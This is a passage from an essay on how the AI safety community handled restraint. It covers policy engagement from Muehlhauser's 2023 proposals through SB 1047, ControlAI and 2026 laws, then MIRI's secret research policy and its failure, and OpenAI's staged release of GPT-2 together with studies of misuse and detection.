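On 17 April 2023, less than a month after the open letter calling for a pause, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He proposed that the American government license frontier model development, track advanced chips, and require a licence to assemble them in large numbers. Developers would have to test their models, let independent auditors evaluate some of them, protect them from theft, and report certain incidents. He also wanted a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly in an emergency, and a narrow exemption from competition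 law so companies could collaborate on safety.

This was a big change for Muehlhauser, who had struggled two years earlier to name a goal worth pursuing. He still warned that any of the twelve might do more harm than good. He said that many people had been asking him for ideas since the recent advances in AI, and that political conditions can shift quickly. So the reversal was due at least as much to demand as to new confidence in the answers. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares.

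His list contains some good evidence for the earlier caution. A year before, he had weakly favoured government support for American chip manufacturing and AI research, but he now weakly expected it to do net harm because it would probably bring advanced AI sooner. If he had lobbied for it in 2022, he would soon have regretted it.

It also contains evidence that the community had not used its time well. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately, although experts had begun drafting. Flynn had predicted in 2017 that many people might have to act at short notice, within a very narrow window. When that window opened, much of the drafting was still unfinished.

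Governments were more receptive than most people had expected. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among 28 countries that signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* records that four senators from both parties hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" in late 2023, and that President Biden issued a wide-ranging executive order that October. One forum covered alignment and "doomsday scenarios", and MIRI's chief executive spoke there.

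Some of this success was due to people who had followed the earlier careers advice and were already working in or near government. But in October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, and quoted critics who thought this served the big AI companies. Taking government jobs had seemed safer than lobbying because it was less conspicuous, but the same low profile looked suspicious once a journalist wrote about it.

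### SB 1047 and the argument over plain speech

The community's first major legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, so it might miss smaller, specialised systems that were just as dangerous.

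Nate Soares used the bill as his main example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Some of his friends had helped draft the bill, and he had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

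Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would set America back in its race with China, and J.D. Vance had said that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares concluded from these remarks that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He thought the mistake was understandable, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He described the bill as more or less a requirement to file such reports, which understates the importance of the audits and the shutdown rule. He also conceded that the veto was consistent with both views and could not be used to settle which was right.

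A critic on LessWrong asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters his version was less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he allowed that this could be hindsight. If he remembered correctly, he and his friend were arguing partly about the bill's purpose, as well as about whether a blunter bill would have passed.

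California has since provided some evidence on the first question. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same senator, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This supports the friend's view that a weaker bill could pass. But the milder terms may not be the only reason it passed, because in the meantime a group of experts appointed by Newsom had issued its report and AI had had another year to improve.

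Soares's evidence on the second question came from private meetings and from seeking endorsements for his book. At one dinner, he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest thing anyone said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a far greater worry. Of about seven national security professionals the authors asked for endorsements, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy.

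Most of the elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly. Politicians who agree only in private can't do much to pass a law. Soares took their reluctance to speak publicly as a sign that the conversation was only beginning.

His critic thought the change in Washington came almost entirely from AI becoming more capable. MIRI records a similar caveat from the friend who had worked on SB 1047, that blunt speech might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before some of the most striking advances. Blunt advocates had also spent those years showing legislators what AI could do, so the effects of their work are hard to separate from those of AI progress.

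Other people disagreed with Soares about honesty rather than tactics. One commenter, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 25%, did not want to tell officials that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because a badly designed stop might make things worse. The commenter compared calling for a stop to Iranian leftists' calls for the Shah to go without specifying what should replace him. Soares can fairly ask people not to conceal their main worry by raising smaller ones, but an official who asks someone like this commenter for their view should also hear their doubts about a stop.

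### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tested the blunt approach on the largest scale. Gabriel Alfour devised its plan, which is to tell ordinary people and politicians about the danger and ask them to help. He explained it in February 2026 in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). He thought most policy groups behaved as if legislators had heard the argument and needed careful persuasion, but in his experience they had never heard it. The staff reached the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails.

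In a little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them, at most three in four, supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction and superintelligence, according to Alfour. The figures are the group's own, and legislators who accept such a meeting are more likely to be sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. Signing a statement is also much easier for a backbencher than voting against the party or finding time for a bill. Still, experts had told ControlAI that its subject was too extreme for politicians, and the 112 supporters show that the experts were wrong about many of them. In Canada, a single employee organised a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed ControlAI's statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

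The head of a European think tank, writing in mid-2026, agreed that most officials had never had the conversation, but doubted that one meeting achieves much. He pointed to a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective persuasion methods researchers know, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He thought officials needed to hear the same message several times from independent people. His view is compatible with ControlAI's results if its briefings mostly found people who were ready to agree and changed few minds.

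He also described how the old reticence continues. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific danger because they feared officials would stop reading. His own think tank refused to sign, but it had earlier removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or permanent human disempowerment, and about 7% raised loss of control more broadly.

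Funding shows the same preference. One advocate counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He had a stake in the comparison because he led the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group that had failed to secure funding. The funders may have had good reasons to turn the group down. But if the ratio is roughly right, people had abandoned the norm against lobbying in public well before they changed what they funded.

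### Money in elections

The first big attempt to elect someone from the community was Flynn's 2022 run for Congress in Oregon. He ran mainly on preventing pandemics, and his campaign didn't involve blunt speech about AI. A political group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, an extraordinary sum for a newcomer in a Democratic primary, and he lost by a wide margin. One member of the community later complained that people had campaigned for him knowing little except that he was an effective altruist. The race provides almost no evidence of how voters respond to AI safety, but it shows that money can't make up for weak local support and may draw hostile attention.

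The industry was the first to spend heavily on AI itself as an election issue. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Safety advocates thus entered the 2026 elections with an AI company's help, against opponents who had started with roughly five times what Anthropic gave.

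When Flynn and Brundage wrote in 2017, nobody had set up a fund of this size to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate AI. Its creation bears on the old fear of lock-in. Waiting gave researchers more time to think, but their opponents got rich in the meantime. The think tank head had a different reservation about election groups. He argued that they aim at the general public and rarely reach the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs decide what governments do.

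### What governments have done

Engagement has produced several binding rules. Besides California's SB 53, New York adopted the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Its code of practice for the most capable models names loss of control as a risk that developers must assess.

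Of the laws in California, New York and Brussels, the European one goes furthest, and safety advocates started work on it earliest. The early start may have helped, but the European Union regulates technology more readily than the United States in any case. The Commission also heard mostly from companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found that 84 of 97 senior Commission meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. None of the three laws includes Muehlhauser's proposal to require a licence to build a frontier model.

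By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had also publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The think tank head who reported this figure said the number was doubling about every five and a half months, which doesn't fit those counts. If the handful was five, the number doubled roughly every 13 or 14 months. The 40 are still only about 7% of Congress, and he thought about three members had pressed for serious action. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for testing, including for loss of control, before release.

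Congress had not turned any of this into a law on frontier AI safety by the autumn of 2026, and the White House was working against regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In September 2026, soon after Amodei's call for a slower pace, Trump rejected guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which cannot be enforced in court.

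The accord looks like a weak result for three years of advocacy, since a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Advocates might say that by signing even a symbolic agreement, companies concede that they need outside checks. But signing may also help companies argue that legislation is unnecessary, which would make safety advocates' task harder than if the accord did not exist.

### Whether earlier engagement would have helped

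Some people who held back now think they were too pessimistic. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that the most pessimistic members of the community had badly underestimated what governments might do, and that he and others had told them so before ChatGPT. Another admitted to having been generally pessimistic about policy from around 2018 to 2021. This commenter had mainly objected that effective altruists were seeking positions of power without any idea of what to do with them, and still thought the complaint was fair. The commenter also thought governments might still intervene in ways that were "actively catastrophically counter-productive".

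Events since then support parts of both positions. Vance, by then vice president, read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if that seemed to be happening. According to MIRI, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed that Vance was intent on a suicidal race, but Soares was encouraged that he was discussing the real problem. Vance's answer is close to what people feared in the 2010s, since he responded to a warning about AI by worrying about China. But he would have known about Chinese competition anyway, and he at least took the question of a pause seriously.

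Soares himself thinks SB 1047's effect on public debate was somewhere between neutral and quite bad, since it may have helped turn Cruz, Vance and some leading Democrats against regulation. Opponents of early lobbying could cite this as the backlash they feared, but Soares blames the bill's timidity. Neither reading explains why public concern has remained about equal in both parties, or why California passed a successor bill within a year.

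Some people still recommend a modified form of waiting. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) advise governments to avoid overregulation in the short term, and argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. This is more useful than the 2017 position because it gives governments something to do now. It resembles the option-value argument but fixes its main weakness, because governments that prepare while they wait should be able to act when they know more.

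The two halves of the old norm deserve different judgments. Declining to push for specific rules was defensible before 2022, when nobody had seen the systems those rules would govern. Muehlhauser's change of mind about subsidies shows how easily a well-informed person could have backed the wrong policy. The think tank head now wants far more advocacy, but thinks the community was probably right, given the evidence in 2022, to expect clumsy outreach to backfire.

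The failure to draft detailed rules and the reluctance to tell officials what people actually believed are harder to defend. Publishing a draft does not commit a government to anything. Most officials would probably have ignored a frank warning in 2018, but some might have remembered it when ChatGPT appeared. The main risk was an arms race, and governments were already moving towards one. Earlier conversations would probably not have produced strong laws by 2023, but they could have given officials who sought help that year some text to start from.

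## MIRI's decision to keep its research unpublished

MIRI adopted a written rule for withholding technical research, whereas people who withheld policy ideas from governments mostly decided for themselves what to circulate. In November 2018 it announced that most of its work would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This is one of the best-documented abstention norms, because Soares explained the reasons and expected drawbacks in the announcement, and MIRI reported two years later how the research had gone.

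### The research it covered

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. They start with a neural network whose internal numbers are more or less random, measure its errors on examples, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to reduce those errors. This can produce a very capable system without anyone understanding how it works.

Soares thought that was dangerous and used evolution to explain why. Natural selection strongly favored one outcome, passing on genes, yet it produced humans who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, developers who train a system hard towards one goal may get a system that pursues another.

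In 2017 MIRI therefore began looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Optimisation here means searching for whatever scores best on some measure. MIRI hoped to find methods that applied as broadly as gradient descent but that people could understand and aim. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had started on a predecessor in about 2015. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. Staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

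MIRI was not trying to compete with deep learning on speed or convenience, and Soares wrote that its methods would not be used for tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon. He expected most outsiders to find the work academically interesting at best.

MIRI's 2014 research agenda had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. The new programme could also use good software engineers, so Soares invited engineers to apply for jobs whose technical content he declined to describe.

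### Interval arithmetic or probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain why work on safety might turn out to be dangerous. The first was interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores the square root of 2 as a single rounded number. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound, say 1.414 and 1.415, so the user knows how large the error could be. Developing this method takes careful thought, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were easy to explain, so that AI developers would adopt them.

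The second was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, though nobody can sort pictures with it alone and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If MIRI's insights played a similar role, publishing them might help people build more capable AI before anyone could make it safe.

Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight was, because its important consequences might be ideas that someone else would have five or ten years later. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releasing results and accept possibly very long delays.

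Uncertainty alone doesn't justify secrecy, though. Suppose that 19 results out of 20 resemble interval arithmetic and would each do one unit of good if published, while the twentieth resembles probability theory and would do harm. If nobody can tell them apart, publishing all 20 is a mistake only if the harm exceeds 19 units. Soares gave no such numbers, but he argued that publishing early results would do very little good. If he was right, a smaller harm would be enough to justify secrecy.

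Soares's example was logical induction, a method MIRI had published for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Machine-learning researchers did not use it, and it wasn't meant for them. It was valuable because it made MIRI slightly less confused about how such reasoning could work. He compared this stage of research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for the equations. Soares had also met many people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their point.

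This argument is in tension with the fear of advancing AI capabilities, because if hardly anyone can use an early result, publishing it will hardly speed anything up. Soares could answer that the danger comes later, after others have developed the idea, but safety researchers could be developing it during the same years. The case for secrecy therefore also has to assume that people building AI would get more out of the idea than people trying to make it safe. That was plausible in 2018, when far more people were building AI than working on its safety.

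Soares recognised that the danger also depended on how soon AGI would arrive. If deep learning was already close to AGI, a new theory would have little chance to influence capabilities research before AGI arrived, and most of the value of MIRI's work would lie in applying it directly to deep-learning systems. Many at MIRI thought this at least plausible, but they disagreed about it, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

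### Thinking without an audience

The most unusual part of the argument concerned how the researchers themselves thought. Soares reported that many of them, including himself, flinched away from new ideas if they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas might help someone build dangerous AI. Working that out took a lot of effort, so they often didn't have the idea at all. He feared that they were avoiding a large set of ideas that might include most of the insights they needed.

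Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted, said that before releasing logical induction, MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. This would let them think more freely, even if their fears were groundless.

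The evidence that secrecy helped research was thin. MIRI had held closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a tedious approval process, and researchers reported that their brainstorming went further. But retreats are stimulating for other reasons too. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2020) observed that small research retreats seemed to produce an unusual number of good conversations, and presumed that much of their energy came from being new and short. The announcement of the policy mentions no comparison between closed and open retreats, so some of the benefit credited to secrecy may have come from the change of scene.

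Soares added that researchers would no longer have to think about how their work looked to others, a benefit that start-up founders also report from working in secret. He did not consider this a major reason by itself.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which secrecy would make the work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
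- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset the first with workshops, internships and a summer programme that had taken 30 fellows that year. He was not very worried about the second, for the reasons he had given about early results, and he expected MIRI to bear most of the others in full. He acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to release something, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

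Because of these drawbacks, MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and had left outreach to others, so it thought it could accept the drawbacks. Soares expected the policy to cause "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

The loss of outside criticism was probably more serious than its place on a list of five suggests. A small group working on a hard conceptual problem can convince itself of something false, and a mistake in a theory of how to build safe AI might not show until someone relied on the theory. One long-standing critic of MIRI's plans contrasted them with cryptography, where researchers around the world spend years trying to break a published scheme before anyone trusts it. He thought MIRI's need for speed and secrecy ruled out anything comparable. MIRI intended to release its findings eventually and could have sought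 this kind of scrutiny then, but it would already have spent years building on any mistakes outsiders found.

### The exception for Evan Hubinger

The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI and announced that his research would remain public by default. He and MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. He worked on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its developers trained it towards, and he believed that progress required collaboration with safety researchers and the wider machine-learning field. He still planned to review each result for possible harm before publishing it.

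A commenter on his announcement who favoured the policy thought any project should be made public, without bureaucracy, if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. The policy existed to remove the pressure to decide too early whether to publish. But the commenter also warned that machine-learning researchers had strong incentives to publish, and would often conclude that something was obviously safe when the evidence didn't support it.

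Another commenter approved of Hubinger's choice for a different reason, arguing that people who accept one wrong secret can find guarding it so tiring that they stop explaining their thinking to outsiders altogether.

Hubinger's work in 2020 gives some idea of how useful the exception was. He published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, several shorter pieces on related schemes, and work on having AI systems debate one another. He also mentored two newcomers who published their own work. Most of this concerned systems built with ordinary machine learning, so people outside MIRI could use it, as they could not use a private replacement for gradient descent. His case doesn't show that the secret projects should also have been public, since his subject and its risks were different.

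### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote in MIRI's annual update that the project had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some of the staff who had worked on it were leaving, some were trying to rescue it, and others had moved to different experiments.

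Soares did not know why the research had failed. He named poor execution, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes, though he and others still had some hope for the theory. He said the work had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. The speed-up he had predicted in 2018 had therefore either not happened or not been large enough. MIRI did not become more optimistic about other people's approaches after its own had failed.

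The update contained almost nothing technical about what the researchers had tried. Others can learn from a failed attempt if they know which ideas did not work and how they failed. Without that information, another group could spend years on the same mistake. MIRI did not include this risk in its 2018 list of the policy's drawbacks, perhaps because Soares was mostly thinking about what to do with successes.

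An employee discussing MIRI's 2025 fundraiser said that an ambitious research push in "2020/2021", involving many people, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. These dates don't match the programme that began in 2017, so the employee may have meant a later project or recalled the dates of the same one loosely. The employee considered MIRI's earlier work on the foundations of agency, much of which it published, a clear success and said its ideas had become basic to wider discussion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the secret research, because outsiders can only take up ideas they have seen.

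The feared loss of funding did not happen at first. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter. But large funders can ask questions in private. When MIRI appealed to the public again in 2025, a reader complained that donors had no way to judge its past work, and suggested that it could at least disclose each secret project's type and the hours spent on it. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was looking for donors willing to back varied experiments without a detailed justification of each.

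MIRI kept the policy when the programme failed. At the end of 2020 it was also withholding most of its other research by default, and it warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. Exceptions besides Hubinger's work included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings. Someone who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers later recalled a confidential period of four or five years. The secrecy seems to have faded as MIRI turned to policy and communications. One researcher wrote after leaving MIRI that they still thought some research should be secret but felt somewhat burned out by the experience.

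### Secrecy between colleagues

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described secrecy that went well beyond not publishing. She recalled that many colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Management told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because answering might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

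Taylor left the year before the announcement, so her account covers the period when the new research was starting, and the rules may have changed afterwards. But it suggests that the written policy formalised an existing practice. It also conflicts with the best argument for that policy. Soares wanted researchers to share half-formed ideas with colleagues before worrying about the consequences, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to ask what their colleagues are doing.

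She also recalled people discouraging her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that a serious discussion among rationalists would make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. Because an estimated date contains no method for building AI, the objection to her post was closer to the fear of hype than to the concern about technical insights that Soares described in 2018.

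Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations with him. His example was about MIRI's long-term plans, and he did not dispute the rule against asking about colleagues' work. Kosoy, a research associate who received MIRI's money but did not know its secrets, thought its leaders were probably acting in good faith. Most of what Taylor wrote about secrecy could be true even if they were, since people can impose a harmful rule for sincere reasons.

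Taylor linked the atmosphere at MIRI to a severe mental-health crisis she had in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, argued that a social circle outside MIRI contributed more to it. Many readers sided with him. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, records that her post fell from more than 200 points to 61 after he commented, while his comment reached 382. The argument over the cause of her illness drew attention away from her description of the research rules but did not refute it.

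Readers disagreed about whether secrecy between colleagues made sense. One called it "nuts", because the people who understood the danger were the ones who most needed to think together. Another answered that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies restrict information to those who need it, because even trustworthy people make mistakes and a leak does less damage if each person knows less. That is a good reason to restrict finished secrets, such as passwords or weapon designs, but a weaker one in exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance which colleague has the missing idea.

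Similar problems recurred after the original programme failed. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small team of mostly inexperienced researchers whom Soares loosely mentored. Kwa (2023) recounted in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas about how intelligence works because they were close to capabilities insights. Soares reasoned that a good team could manage without these ideas, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

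The team could share its own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, the team couldn't easily tell whose idea was whose. They would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which before publishing anything, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. One fear was that MIRI's way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers, and from them to OpenAI. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this fear and that the team should have shared more.

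Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The team produced no impressive research, and by the end Kwa was no longer very worried about sharing most of its work.

Jeremy Gillen, who joined the same team later, found the rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He said communication problems with Soares roughly halved the team's speed, but he did not blame secrecy for them. Kwa attributed much of the failure to inexperience, a lack of concrete problems and Soares's unusual way of working.

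### How much the secrecy mattered

The 2017 programme's failure does not show that secrecy was the cause. At most a few dozen people were trying to replace the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI, and they would probably have failed even if MIRI had published their research. MIRI's published research had not solved alignment either. The accounts by Taylor and Kwa make it plausible that secrecy slowed the work, but Taylor saw only the beginning of the programme and Kwa arrived after it had failed. Kwa and his interviewer had both heard former employees complain that managers gave them pieces to build without explaining the purpose. These second-hand reports are the nearest thing to evidence about the years in between.

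It is also hard to say what danger the policy averted. MIRI was researching an alternative to gradient descent, and companies went on to build much more capable systems with gradient descent. Soares did not expect MIRI's methods to classify cat pictures, and he later gave up on them, so they would probably have been of little use to those companies. But he worried about general concepts that might carry over to other methods, and outsiders can't check whether MIRI found any.

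The speed of later progress weakens the case for secrecy, by Soares's own reasoning. ChatGPT appeared four years after the announcement and came from the deep-learning methods that MIRI had been trying to replace. If a dangerous system comes from the same methods before long, a theory published in 2018 would have had little time to change how people build AI. Soares had allowed for this possibility but chose secrecy in case progress was slower, which was reasonable given how much his colleagues disagreed about the timing.

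MIRI therefore had a stronger case for withholding particular technical results than for the wider secrecy around them. It could have let its own researchers discuss its ideas freely with each other while keeping them from the public, and it could have shown them in confidence to a few critics with no stake in the project. Soares had left open the option of sharing findings with selected groups.

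Kwa went further and suggested that a team could work in public until it started to produce impressive results, and only then become secretive. He thought this would limit the danger because a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. But someone defending MIRI's internal rules had earlier argued that by the time people know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up a way of keeping it. Kwa's approach looks better for a team that is stuck, as his was, because that is when a team most needs criticism and it has little to leak. It is riskier for a team that might not recognise an important result until someone else has used it, which is what worried Soares in 2018.

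## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Three months after MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private, OpenAI tried a milder kind of restraint with its language model GPT-2. It published a paper describing the model but withheld the full version, then released larger and larger versions over nine months, an approach that became known as staged release.

OpenAI had signalled something like this in its 2018 charter. It was still publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It therefore limited who received its models, but had no plans to stop building more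 capable ones.

### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though it usually needed a few attempts. About half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

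OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the parameter values needed to run it. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but a language model would greatly reduce the work involved.

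OpenAI also wanted to try out a publication norm before a more dangerous model made one necessary. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had long debated when to publish risky work, and OpenAI hoped its example would help AI researchers do the same. The trial might have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

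OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It did not try to hold back the underlying research, which it thought nobody could control "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". MIRI might have considered such a slowdown a benefit.

### Four releases in nine months

Larger versions of GPT-2 tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI expected smaller ones to be less useful to people with bad intentions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI could study each version in use before deciding whether to release the next. Most of them worked at OpenAI, including Miles Brundage, who had earlier written the careers guide on AI policy.

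| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI initially announced slightly lower parameter counts, such as 117 million for the smallest model, and later corrected them. The credibility scores come from a survey OpenAI reported in November.

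OpenAI released the second version in May, reasoning that many other organisations could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners. Four universities and institutes studied whether people believed the model's writing, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output.

On 20 August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. By then the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the version OpenAI was still withholding. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the final release on 5 November. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". In those last months the delay probably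 protected very few people and served mainly as practice at staged release.

### Credibility, detection and misuse

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist might. For a later study, Kreps and McCain generated the articles automatically and asked people to rate their clarity, accuracy and believability. Many participants noticed errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

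In the November survey, increasing the model's size from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised its credibility score by 0.65 points, but increasing it to 1.5 billion added only 0.19. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. That was reasonable, since the 774-million model was already public. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the one OpenAI released in May, and a developer who compares each model only with the last one could eventually release something dangerous after a series of small increases.

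The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models wrote fairly consistent propaganda for each, which showed that extremists could use GPT-2 for this purpose but not that any of them wanted to.

GPT-2's writing proved difficult to detect. OpenAI's simplest detector distinguished the smallest model's writing from human writing with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with only 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. By November, OpenAI had a detector based on another language model, RoBERTa, that was about 95% accurate.

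Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 written by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten posts. OpenAI thought a working system might need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

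OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how they might misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they had written code for it or carried out their ideas. Most seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues believed press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. This was a small case of what Bostrom called an attention hazard, since OpenAI's warning had drawn the interest of the people the company was worried about.

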